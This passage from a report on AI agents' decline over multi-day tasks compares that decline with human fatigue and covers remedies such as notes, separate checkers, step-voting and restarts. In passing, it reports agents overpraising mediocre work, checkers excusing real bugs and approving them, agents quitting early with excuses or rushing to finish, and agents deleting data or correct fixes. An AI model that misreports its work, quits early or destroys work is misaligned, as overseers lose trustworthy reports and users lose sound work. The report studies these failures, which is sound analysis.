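More recently, Wang and colleagues sorted failures into seven categories that can overlap, since in a single run an agent may forget a constraint, then make a false assumption, then build further mistakes on it. In one database example, an agent deletes the backup before it has finished copying the data, which could be called a planning error or a forgotten precaution. A language model did most of the sorting, and when people labelled 40 of the runs to check it, they agreed with one another only moderately well. The finding that forgetting grows with task length is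 plausible, but the exact share of failures attributed to forgetting depends on who does the labelling.

### Successes that took days

During the same period, AI systems also produced important results after days of work. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that their solutions can reach infinite speed under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

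This was a group effort. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they worked 880,000 hours in total, or about a century. But each agent may have kept going for only a small part of the 88 hours. The answer was also easy to trust because a computer had checked the proof.

In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in the theory of quantum computing. The conjecture concerns yes-or-no questions about a large body of data. Its proof means that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer such a question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of its run.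 A research system can start and stop many instances of a model, so a three-day run doesn't imply one continuous three-day record. The proof checker Lean certified the result, and Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had read and understood the proof.

The attack on HAWK comes closest to one model working alone on one problem, though the model worked with one human researcher. HAWK was a candidate American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

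The $100,000 bill suggests that more than one instance was at work. A simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 costs $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so the same amount would pay for more than 120 simulated years. This is only weak evidence, because prices differ between models and hard mathematics may need far more reasoning per step than running a vending machine. Cryptographers could check the attack themselves without trusting the model that found it, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

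None of these three results clearly shows a single agent staying coherent for days. The vending machine runs are better evidence of that, because one agent with one bank account handles thousands of messages and still bargains sensibly in the tenth month.

### What the successes had in common

An agent can work on a hopeless approach to a proof for six hours and leave the problem unchanged. But if it enters a wrong figure in a ledger, its next edit starts from that error, and if it buys unwanted stock, the money is gone.

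A search for a proof also needs only one success. Suppose that each of 10,000 agents has one chance in a thousand of finding a proof, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>,

or more than 99.99%. A reliable checker can then throw away everything the others produced. Real agents share the same weaknesses and may divide up the work instead of repeating it, so the true odds are different, but the advantage is real. The owner of a single vending machine can't run it 10,000 times and keep the best year.

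Checks help only if the agent uses them at the right moment. The early Vending-Bench agents could look in the storage room at any time, but many acted on an expected delivery date instead. The five coding agents that destroyed a correct repair had no copy of the known repair to check theirs against and see that they could stop. In the search for a formal proof, the task includes a test for whether the proof is finished.

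Checking during the work can't explain everything, however. In the main Microsoft experiment the models couldn't run code, and 17 of the 19 still preserved Python files almost perfectly. Laban and colleagues point to earlier findings that models do best in fields where developers can reward verifiable results during training. Agents trained this way may therefore make fewer mistakes in those fields even when nobody checks their work.

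The successes and failures are hard to compare for two reasons. Companies announce the proofs their systems find but have little reason to announce the multi-day searches that found nothing, so outsiders don't know the success rate. Vending-Bench and the Microsoft study, by contrast, count every run. The successes also came from some of the strongest models of 2026, while the Sonnet model that wrote the letter to the FBI was released in 2024.

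A recent experiment, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, removes the second difference by having agents start real businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each launched five businesses on 30 November, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All fifteen businesses lost money, and together they made twelve sales. Astra came first with an average loss of $89, having sold nothing and spent little on advertising.

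Few human founders turn a profit within four days either, and the losses don't show that the agents got worse as the hours passed. The run lasted 77 hours, nearly as long as the Navier–Stokes search, and used models at least as recent as the ones that found the proofs, but the agents had no equivalent of a proof checker for a business idea. They could only find out whether anybody wanted a same-day funeral programme by paying for advertisements and waiting for customers.

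## Can restarts, notes and checks do what rest does for people?

A person still knows the job after a night's sleep, but a restarted agent loses everything it had learned about the work, along with the old mistakes and clutter in its context. Developers therefore combine restarts with written notes, so that a fresh instance can continue the job, and with checks, so that it doesn't inherit hidden mistakes. These methods have kept software projects going for days and an artificial puzzle going for a million steps. How well they work depends mostly on whether the job can be divided into parts and whether anyone can tell if each part was done well.

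### Notes for the next shift

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) compares the problem to a software project staffed by engineers who work in shifts and remember nothing of the previous shift. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.) Compaction alone did not solve it. When Anthropic's engineers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a copy of the company's chat website, the agent often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with a feature half finished. The next session then had to guess what had happened. Later in the project, a new instance would see how much already worked and declare the job done.

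The engineers changed the first session so that it writes a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing, along with a progress file and a script that starts the application. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026) sets out the fixed routine that every later session follows. The agent reads the progress file, starts the application, makes sure it still runs, and picks one failing feature. It builds that feature and tests it in a web browser. If the feature works, the agent saves the code and marks the feature as passing, and a fresh instance takes the next one. An instance that starts late in the project can't easily mistake a half-built website for a finished one, because the list shows what is missing.

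Good notes also record what didn't work. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program that predicts the faint afterglow of the Big Bang. The agent's notes listed which methods had failed and why, since otherwise each new session would try them again. After a few days, the program agreed with an established one to within 1% on its main outputs, though not in every case. An earlier version of the account, Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), mentions that the agent had to be restarted several times during those days.

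Mishra-Sharma also found that models sometimes stop early with an excuse such as "It's getting late, let's pick back up again tomorrow". The usual remedy is a Ralph loop, a short script that runs whenever the agent claims to have finished. It prompts the agent to check whether it has and sends it back to work, up to a set number of times. The agent typically admits that the work falls short and carries on.

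Notes can preserve mistakes as well as discoveries. *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (Martin, 2026) describes an agent that recorded its own location incorrectly while playing a Pokémon game. In all five runs that used those notes, the agent fell through the same trapdoor. It avoided the trapdoor after a separate process compared the notes with records of earlier sessions and corrected them.

Anthropic calls this process "dreaming". It edits files and leaves the model itself unchanged, so it is closer to editing a colleague's notes than to a night's rest. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that completion rates rose about sixfold when Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, tested dreaming. That figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate or the number of tasks.

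A scaffold can also keep the full record outside the context window, as Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes. If a summary leaves something out, the agent can look it up in the record, and if the scaffold crashes, a new one can resume from the last recorded event. Looking things up helps only when the agent knows there is something to look for. The agent in the online shop, whose summary omitted the rule about past orders, would have had no reason to search for it.

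Another way to keep a context short is to delegate side tasks. A lead agent investigating a fault can send one sub-agent through the error logs and another through customers' complaints. Each reads its material in its own context and reports what it found. This follows Anthropic's advice to engineers to give a model the smallest set of tokens that will do the job. But the lead agent then depends on what the sub-agents include in their reports.

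### A separate checker

The weak point in the routine above is that the agent that builds a feature also decides whether it works. In *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), Anthropic reports that agents confidently praise their own work even when a person can see that it is mediocre. Its engineers therefore had a second agent, with its own context and instructions, check the work.

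They compared the two arrangements by asking each for a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked finished, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the keyboard. A team of a planner, a builder and a checker produced games that people could play. The checker opened the program in a browser and tested it as a customer would use it, with 27 criteria for the level editor alone. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the team's run took about six hours and cost about $200, more than 20 times as much as the single agent's. Each arrangement was run only once, and the planner had also expanded the request into 16 features, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the checker.

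Even with the two roles separated, early versions of the checker found real bugs, explained them away as minor, and approved the work. The engineers had to read the checker's logs and rewrite its instructions several times before they found its judgements reasonable. In its own tests of a similar product, Anthropic found that a separate grader raised task success by up to 10 percentage points, with the largest gains on the hardest problems.

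Checks that don't rely on a language model's judgement can help much more. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a test in which models plan multi-day trips under many constraints. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan 0.6% of the time and stronger reasoning models about 10%. Combining reasoning models with outside programs and critics that checked the plans raised the best result to about 65%. In another study they cite, giving ten agents more attempts at each task did not reliably help, partly because the agents couldn't tell which attempt had succeeded. Chen and colleagues conclude that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside information.

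A checker also helps less on jobs the builder can already do alone. Anthropic's engineers found that with Claude Opus 4.6, the checker had become an unnecessary expense on easier jobs. They stopped dividing the work into separate features and used the checker only after the builder had finished. In one run, which took about four hours and cost $124, the builder worked coherently for more than two hours on a music production program. The checker still found that users couldn't move clips and that the record button recorded nothing.

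### Voting on every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) went much further and used fresh instances for every step. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. A larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models working alone had rarely got beyond six disks, which take 63 moves.

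Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. For each move, an instance receives the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and replies with the next move and the new position. The scaffold puts the same question to several instances until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose each answer is right with probability *p* and, in the worst case, all the wrong answers agree. The right answer then wins with probability

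1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

Without voting, a model that makes one error in a thousand answers would make about a thousand errors over the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of a perfect solution, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and MAKER completed all the moves without an error.

The method needed at least three answers for every move, or more than three million in total. For longer tasks, the cost of running the model grows only slightly faster than the number of steps *s*, in proportion to *s* × ln(*s*), because the required lead rises very slowly. But the pieces have to stay small, because two instances that each plan thousands of moves will seldom agree on every one. By the paper's formula, if instances make one error per thousand moves, giving each instance 10,000 moves at a time would make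 the job more than 10,000 times as expensive.

Voting removes random errors but can entrench errors that the instances share. If the model gets a move right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right move 23% of the time, and requiring a longer lead lowers that chance further. Some moves were unusually difficult for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce shared errors, Meyerson and colleagues discarded every answer that was badly formatted or reached the 750-token limit, since both were signs of confused reasoning.

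MAKER shows that a model with a small error rate can complete a long chain of steps, but not that the same method would work for an agent's ordinary tasks. The instances received a complete strategy for a puzzle that a short computer program can solve. Nobody can write out such a strategy for a software bug before finding the cause, and a simple vote might count two good repairs as disagreeing because they look different. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results for a version that also decides how to divide the task, but they tried it only on multiplying large numbers.

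### A 160-hour project

An idealised example shows how much restarts and checks can gain together. Suppose a project would take a skilled person 160 hours, or four working weeks, and an agent has a constant hazard with a half-life of 27 hours. In a single attempt it succeeds

2<sup>−160/27</sup> = 1.6% of the time.

If the project is split into 20 parts of eight hours each, the agent has a 2<sup>−8/27</sup> = 81.4% chance of passing each part. If nobody checks the parts, splitting the project doesn't improve the odds, because the chance of passing all 20 is still 0.814<sup>20</sup> = 1.6%.

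With a perfect check after each part, a fresh instance can repeat any part that fails. Each part then takes 1.23 attempts on average, and the whole project takes

160 ÷ 0.814 ≈ 197 hours of work.

With a perfect check only at the end, the agent would need about 61 attempts at the whole project, or nearly 10,000 hours. Each failure would lose 160 hours of work, compared with eight in the other case.

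If the checker misses one failed part in ten, an accepted part is sound with probability

0.814 ÷ (0.814 + 0.186 × 0.1) = 97.8%,

and all 20 are sound about 64% of the time.

| Failed parts that the checker misses | Hours of work | Chance that the finished project is sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 197 | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 196 | 96% |
| 1 in 10 | 192 | 64% |
| 1 in 2 | 176 | 12% |
| All (no check) | 160 | 1.6% |

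A poor checker saves a little work but ruins the result. The hours here are human working time, so an agent that works five times as fast as a person would finish the 197 hours of work in about 40. Checking also takes time, and at an hour per attempt it would add about 25 hours to the project.

Shorter parts waste less work when something fails, but they require more handovers. If each attempt begins with an hour of reading the notes and the code, the project takes 221 hours with eight-hour parts and 328 with one-hour parts. The total is lowest with parts of about six hours. MAKER could use a new instance for every move because each handover was only a few lines about disks.

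### Where real projects differ

The example assumes that the project divides cleanly, that handovers lose nothing and that errors are visible. All three assumptions held for long stretches of the largest project of this kind with a detailed public account, but each failed at some point. In that project, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Carlini had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions of Claude Opus 4.6 produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. Even if all 16 agents ran day and night, the average session lasted only about 2.7 hours.

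The work divided easily at first, because each agent could pick a different failing test. Then the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which the compiler had to translate as a whole. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, translate most of the kernel's files and the new compiler translate the rest, so each agent could look for bugs in different files. Some pairs of files still failed together, although each file worked separately.

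Other work is harder to divide among agents. In the Big Bang program, a small error in an early calculation shifts everything after it, and Mishra-Sharma suggests that a single agent working in sequence may do such a job better than a team. *Agentic Engineering* cites a Google DeepMind experiment with 180 set-ups, in which adding agents lowered performance on sequential reasoning by 39–70%.

New work can also break parts that were already finished. Late in the compiler project, new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini added automatic tests to block such changes, but the problem returned as the compiler approached the limit of what the model could do. In the 160-hour example, even with a perfect check on every new part, the chance of a sound result falls from 100% to 68% if each part after the first has a 2% chance of damaging earlier work unnoticed.

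The same arithmetic applies to handovers. If each of the 19 handovers has a 2% chance of losing something essential, the project again succeeds 68% of the time. The half-finished features, the wrong note about a trapdoor and the forgotten rule about past orders are losses of this kind, and a check on the next part may not reveal them.

Whether an error is noticed depends on who or what is checking. Carlini concluded that the tests must be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agent solves the wrong problem. For a while, the agent writing the Big Bang program tested it with only one set of physical values, so it missed errors that appeared with other values. The checker of the music program could press every button but could not hear the music. People who listened thought the program was well developed but the music was poor.

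Passing tests is also weak evidence that the code is well designed. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who has built several widely used compilers, reviewed the agents' compiler and was generally impressed. But Lattner thinks design and stewardship matter more once AI automates coding, and these are hard to turn into a list of features that pass or fail.

### Does a restart throw away a steadier agent?

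Restarts might do harm even when the notes are perfect. In the pooled data, the hazard falls as tasks get longer. If an agent really becomes safer as it works, replacing it every eight hours would return the work to the most dangerous part of a run 20 times.

The Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 shows how large this effect could be. If the 50% horizon stays at 27 hours, a single agent would complete the 160-hour project 13% of the time. A fresh instance would pass an eight-hour part 72% of the time, whereas an agent that had survived to hour 152 would pass the last eight hours 94% of the time. At 72% per part, 20 fresh instances in a row, without checks, would complete only about one project in 800.

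Checks would still make restarts worthwhile. With a perfect check after each part, the project takes about 223 hours instead of 197, whereas repeating the whole project until it succeeds takes about 1,200. So even if the objection is right about the hazard, it mainly counts against restarts without checks. It would also be a reason to let an agent that has passed a check carry on, instead of replacing it on a schedule.

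Whether the objection is right depends on why the hazard falls. If an agent becomes steadier the longer it goes without failing, a restart loses that steadiness. If the fall only reflects a mix of easy and hard tasks, a fresh instance is as likely to succeed at the next part as the old one, and the only drawback of restarting is the handover. Zhao's comparison of repeated runs found no clear evidence that the hazard falls within a task, which favours the second explanation without proving it. A restart could even lower the hazard for models that copy their own earlier errors.

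An agent may get steadier because it has learned how the code works and which repairs fail. Good notes can preserve much of that knowledge, so a fresh instance would start with more than the first one had. To measure the advantage that notes don't preserve, an experimenter could stop a set of runs halfway, let half of them continue and give the others to fresh instances with notes. Anthropic's engineers dropped restarts when a newer model no longer rushed to finish, but they have not published such a comparison.

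If mixed difficulty does explain the falling hazard, the 160-hour calculation has another weakness, because it assumes that a second attempt at any part has the same 81% chance of success as the first. Suppose the agent passes 16 of the parts 95% of the time and the other four only 27% of the time. The average is still 81%, but with perfect checks the project takes about 253 hours, nearly half of them spent on the four hard parts. With a checker that misses one failure in ten, the chance of a sound result drops from 64% to 35%, because the agent submits many bad versions of the hard parts and the checker has more chances to let one through. If the agent can't do one of the parts at all, fresh instances will never finish the project, and an imperfect checker will eventually accept a failure.

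## Does the decline behave like human fatigue?

The decline of AI agents is much closer to the kind of human fatigue that sets in within half an hour and lifts after a telephone call than it is to sleepiness. A fresh instance can replace a struggling agent within seconds, far faster than a night's sleep restores a tired person.

### How people tire

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its radar operators kept missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory task he built to imitate their job. Observers watched a pointer move round a blank face in regular jumps and had to report its rare double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, the share they caught fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

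Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). Urging the observers to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment by another researcher, 30-second interruptions every five minutes helped a great deal.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. An observer might miss more signals because double jumps have become harder to tell from ordinary ones, or because the observer now wants to be surer before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure of sensitivity,

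*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a rate into a distance on the bell curve. An observer who catches 84% of double jumps and wrongly reports 2% of ordinary ones has a *d*′ of about 3. If hits fall to 69% and false alarms to 0.5%, *d*′ is still about 3, so the observer has only become more cautious. If hits fall to 69% while false alarms stay at 2%, *d*′ drops to about 2.5. Early experiments found both patterns, and Klein and Feltmate add the possibility that observers simply look away or daydream for part of the watch.

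Lack of sleep does more lasting damage. In a 2003 experiment, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues restricted healthy adults to four or six hours of sleep a night for two weeks. Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* points out that only the four-hour group did as badly as people who had gone two nights without sleep, and only on two of the tests, though summaries often leave out these limits. On those tests, the six-hour group did about as badly as people who had missed one night. The participants were largely unaware of how far they had declined. In an earlier experiment, people seemed to need two full nights of sleep to recover from a run of short nights.

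Long working weeks can also reduce output per hour. In *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014), the economist John Pencavel studied British munition workers of the First World War, most of them women. Their output rose in proportion to their hours up to a threshold, and more slowly beyond it. Government Executive's *You Really Can Work Longer Hours Without Killing Your Productivity* (2014) puts the threshold at 49 hours a week, but overstates the finding by claiming that longer hours don't improve output. Output still rose beyond the threshold. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), Pencavel compared each week's output with the hours worked in neighbouring weeks, on the idea that a long week leaves too little time to recover before the next.

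The obvious explanation for these declines, that work uses something up, has good support for sleep but weak support for mental effort. The best-known version of the idea for mental effort, ego depletion, held that one act of self-control leaves less self-control for the next. In 2016, 23 laboratories tried to reproduce the effect with more than 2,000 participants and found an effect close to zero.

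Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed a different account in 2013. They argued that the feeling of effort measures what a person gives up by carrying on, above all the chance to do something else with the same attention. On this view, a bored radar operator's tiredness is a signal to consider other uses for their mind, and does not mean that any resource has run out. *When do we experience effort?* quotes this account and rejects it, so the question is still open. It matters for AI agents because a model has no store of energy to use up, so on the depletion view it could not be fatigued. On Kurzban's view, something that only made the worker less inclined to go on could count as fatigue.

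Research on human fatigue suggests five tests. An agent that tires should make more errors the longer it works, even if the work gets no harder. It should keep making more errors after it switches to a new task. It should need time to recover. Something should have changed in the agent itself, not only in the record it works from. And it should become less willing to continue.

### More errors at the same difficulty

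Agents come closest to passing this test. In the running-sum experiment, accuracy on single turns fell even though every turn required the same small operation. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) reports a much steeper fall in 100-turn conversations about budgets, stock, laboratory liquids and project deadlines. Each turn contains events, such as a delivery of 40 crates, and a question, such as how many crates a warehouse now holds. The model saw the whole history in one group of conversations, and in the other it saw only the new turn and a correct summary of the current state, written by a separate program.

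| Correct answers | Turns 1–5, full history | Turns 6–20, full history | Turns 21–100, full history | Turns 21–100, correct summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

The collapse also happened in conversations where every question was easy. It was steep at first and then nearly level, much like Mackworth's curve, but the resemblance means little because a model that gets only 9% right can't get much worse.

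Şenol held the questions constant, but their difficulty still depended on what the model was given. To answer question 80, a model with the full history has to combine events from 80 turns, while a model with the summary needs to apply only one update. Şenol accepts that the experiment can't separate the effects of the length of the history, the number of updates and the model's own accumulated errors. All three models are also old or small. Even the hardest questions were too easy for a newer open model, Gemma 4 31B, so the test wasn't informative for that model.

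An AI agent's mistakes don't look like a tired person's. In one early vigilance study that Klein and Feltmate describe, both hits and false alarms became rarer as the watch went on. In Serval's test of duplicate recognition, false alarms became more common as the number of old codes to confuse with new ones grew, a problem that a human watcher doesn't have.

Tired people also become erratic. Standard vigilance tests measure how uneven a person's reaction times are and how often they fail to respond at all. Şenol asked GPT-4o-mini for several answers to the same question and measured how similar they were. The answers became more consistent over the conversation, with similarity rising from 0.94 to 0.98, while accuracy fell to 8%. We would expect this if the model was reasoning consistently from a false picture of the stock.

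People often get better at a job they repeat, as Sinha and colleagues point out. An agent can learn from the record of its current run, but the model itself doesn't improve with practice unless someone retrains it.

### Does the trouble follow the agent to a new task?

In Van Dongen's experiment, people who slept four hours a night did worse both at watching for signals and at matching digits to symbols. This kind of fatigue is a state of the person, so it affects whatever they do next.

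The limited evidence on agents points the other way. Within a single job, Serval's model got worse at spotting duplicates but not at keeping its counter. Nobody appears to have run the direct test, in which an agent keeps accounts for 300 turns and then translates a paragraph in the same context. For comparison, a second agent would translate the same paragraph after being given the same amount of text without having done the work. If both did equally badly, the cause would be the length of the text rather than the work.

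The 2026 experiment *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* tested for a different kind of carry-over. The experimenters told Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro that they were "Worker C" in a team of four and had them summarise a technical document. In half of the 3,680 sessions, the manager accepted the summary quickly. In the other half, the manager rejected good work five or six times, saying only that it still didn't fully meet the instructions. The experimenters also varied the pay, how polite the manager was and whether poorly performing workers risked being shut down. Each model then answered a survey about politics and work.

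After the repeated rejections, models were more likely to question whether the system they worked in was legitimate. Their answers shifted by about 2–5% of the range of a seven-point scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. Pay and manners made little difference. A new context window brought the answers back to normal. But in a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions, notes that models wrote for future instances shifted the answers of instances that had only done easy work.

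This study comes closest to testing agents under drudgery, but it shows less about fatigue than its title suggests. Six rounds of revision is a short job by 2026 standards. The harsh condition also combined more work with unfair treatment, so the unfairness alone may explain the result. Some of the models' writing showed that they had identified the situation as a test. The experimenters describe the answers as a kind of role-play, in which a model trained on many complaints by people in bad jobs produces similar ones. They did not test whether the next summary was any worse, which is what an employer would want to know.

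The result on notes is still useful. A person can resent a bad job even after a holiday, whereas an agent's resentment disappears when the text is removed and returns if someone copies the text into a new session.

### Does recovery take time?

Suppose the agent working on the discount bug has reached step 130 and started to repeat itself. The operator pauses it at six in the evening and resumes it at nine the next morning. The scaffold sends the model the same record it would have sent the night before, so the fifteen-hour break makes no difference. If the operator instead gives the job to a fresh instance with a page of good notes, that instance starts at full ability within seconds, without resting.

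Two nights of sleep help a person who has slept badly, but a new notebook doesn't. The reverse is true of an agent's decline, which strongly suggests that it is a different condition from human sleepiness.

The comparison with boredom is less clear-cut. Mackworth's observers improved after a telephone call, which does little or nothing to restore the body. Slow recovery therefore distinguishes agents from sleepy people better than from bored ones. Still, a call helps an observer who goes on watching the same pointer, whereas an interruption doesn't help an agent whose record still holds the same 200,000 tokens, and it makes that record longer.

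An agent that restarts loses any memory of the task that its notes left out, and waiting does not restore it. A person who rests regains energy and still remembers nearly everything they knew.

### A changed worker or a changed record?

A language model's next output depends on two things:

chance of each possible output = *f*(weights, input).

Only the input changes during a run, so a new copy of the model given the record from step 130 would be just as likely to make a mistake as the copy that produced it. With a clean input, the copy that produced the record would do as well as it did on its first step. Computers do store some intermediate results between steps to save time, but they can recalculate those from the text, so nothing besides the text could carry fatigue from one step to the next.

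Şenol's other experiment comes close to making this swap. Models received 48 school mathematics problems piece by piece, over four to nine turns. They saw all the user's messages in both versions, but saw their own earlier replies in only one. Without the replies, GPT-4o-mini's success at the final turn rose from 69% to 90%, and Mistral-7B's rose from 6% to 35%. Llama-4 Scout's rose from 85% to 96%, a difference that could be chance. Removing the replies also made the text shorter, so their content may not account for all of the improvement, but either way the improvement came from editing the record.

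Marwah and colleagues, who gave the name "cognitive fatigue" to decline in long outputs, do measure something inside the model. Their index is

fatigue = 0.40*A* + 0.35*E* + 0.25*D*.

Each term runs from 0 to 1. *A* is the loss of attention to the original prompt, *E* is how far the model's uncertainty about the next token lies outside a normal range, and *D* is how far its internal state has moved since the end of the prompt. The index correlated strongly with repetitive writing (0.82 to 0.86). But the texts were at most 120 tokens long, and the index rose sharply within the first five tokens, which is too early to resemble human fatigue. *D* also rises whenever a text moves away from its prompt, even if the writing doesn't get worse. Marwah and colleagues call the name "an intentional analogy" and warn readers not to take it literally.

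*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) is just as cautious. It borrows from vigilance research the idea that a model's behaviour may change when failures become very rare, but it treats the human decline as a matter of attention and physiology with "no obvious analogue in a stateless next-token predictor". "Stateless" is a fair description of the model between steps, but less so of an agent, whose record and files hold a state that can deteriorate.

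### Does the agent become less willing to go on?

The decline superficially resembles human fatigue in some agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish when its context window seemed nearly full, and other agents have stopped work, saying it was getting late. The best measurements of falling effort come from *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which gave six models up to six hours of uninterrupted work on each of 75 machine-learning competitions and recorded the length of each response. The average length was 30–45% lower in hours three to five than in the first two hours. Claude Opus 5 fell from 1,008 tokens per response to 555, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 337 to 214.

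Li and colleagues treat response length as a sign of how hard a model is reasoning. They expected it to rise, because improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Responses may have become shorter for more ordinary reasons. An agent may need a long response to design its first solution and a short one to change a setting and run it again. Runs that finished early also drop out of the later average, so the earlier and later averages may cover different mixtures of tasks.

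The remedy resembles a shift system. Two different models take turns on the same files, switching after at most five experiments, and each starts its turn with an empty context. Responses stayed at 86% of their early length, compared with 61% when the same models worked alone. The best pair, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, won medals in 78.2% of the competitions, while the stronger of the two won medals in 72.4% on its own.

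Rest may not explain the improvement, because each change of shift brought in a different model as well as an empty context, and a second model may find what the first one missed. Other results from the same experiments are also hard to explain by fatigue. When GPT-5.6 Sol started and worked with Kimi K3, the pair won medals in 70.7% of competitions with the five-experiment limit and 77.3% when each model could work until it stopped on its own. Without the limit, GPT-5.6 Sol took up about four-fifths of the time, and on 56 of the 75 tasks its partner had not yet responded fifteen minutes before the end. But when Kimi K3 started, the limit raised the rate from 56.0% to 66.7%. Changing over more often didn't help. Limits of one, three and five experiments produced 49, 50 and 53 medals, differences small enough to be due to chance.

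Falling effort fits the opportunity-cost account of human fatigue fairly well. Scores in these competitions improved quickly at first and then barely moved, so late in the run the agents had little to gain from thinking at length. An experimenter could test whether they were responding to this by offering them a new source of large gains in the fifth hour, such as a new set of data. If their responses lengthened again, the agents had been saving effort, but if the responses stayed short, the long record would be the likelier cause.

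A model can also seem reluctant, as if it had given up, because it is copying its own earlier replies. In Şenol's mathematics problems, a model was supposed to reply that it needed more information until it had all the facts. When Mistral-7B could see its earlier replies, it often still said this at the last turn, even though it had everything it needed. It answered the problem when those replies were left out.

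### Cluttered notes and changes of shift

Within a run, an agent is more like a well-rested, healthy person working from terrible notes than a tired one. An accountant with no memory of the client would have to reread a 400-page file before every entry. If the file contained old balances, crossed-out plans and a wrong total that nobody had flagged, the accountant would make more mistakes as it grew. The blog post on overworked agents makes a similar comparison to the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories and depends on notes and tattoos.

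This comparison predicts the right remedies. The accountant would be helped by a correct one-page summary, but not by a holiday. Such a summary helped in Şenol's long conversations, where by turn 100 it had cut the input from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. The comparison also explains why the decline depends so much on the kind of work, because only some entries need the old pages. It falls short in describing how models use the file. An accountant who sees ten wrong sums doesn't usually start adding wrongly, but models without reasoning did.

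A hospital shift change is a closer analogy for what happens between runs. The arriving nurse is alert and competent but hasn't met the patient, and the danger is that the night nurse forgot to write something down. Agents are worse off in one respect, because the day nurse can phone the night nurse, while a closed instance can be consulted only through the record it left. If the scaffold saved the full record, an operator can restart the instance from it and ask.

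Neither comparison covers an agent that stops early because its training rewarded finishing hastily. That is closer to a bad working habit, and it would show up even when the file is short and the notes are perfect.

### Is "fatigue" still a useful word?

The best argument for calling the decline "fatigue" rests on its practical effects, whatever the mechanism. Fatigue matters to an employer because it limits how long someone can usefully work without a break, and an agent's decline does the same. The sensible precautions are also much alike: keeping shifts short, writing things down, having someone else check the work, and not leaving the most delicate part until the end. If psychologists doubt that mental effort drains a reserve in people, the lack of such a reserve in agents is hardly a reason to reject the term for them.

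Like human fatigue, the decline in agents is hard to notice. Van Dongen's participants didn't notice their own decline. In Şenol's conversations, the models' replies stayed fluent and almost as coherent as before while the answers went wrong, so a supervisor who checked only whether the replies made sense would have missed the problem. In Şenol's simulations, even monitors that knew the right answers could reliably detect a drop in accuracy from a single conversation only if it was about 50 percentage points, though they could detect a 10-point drop by pooling 18 conversations. Airlines and hospitals don't rely on tired staff to report their own fatigue, and operators of agents have similar reasons to use outside checks.

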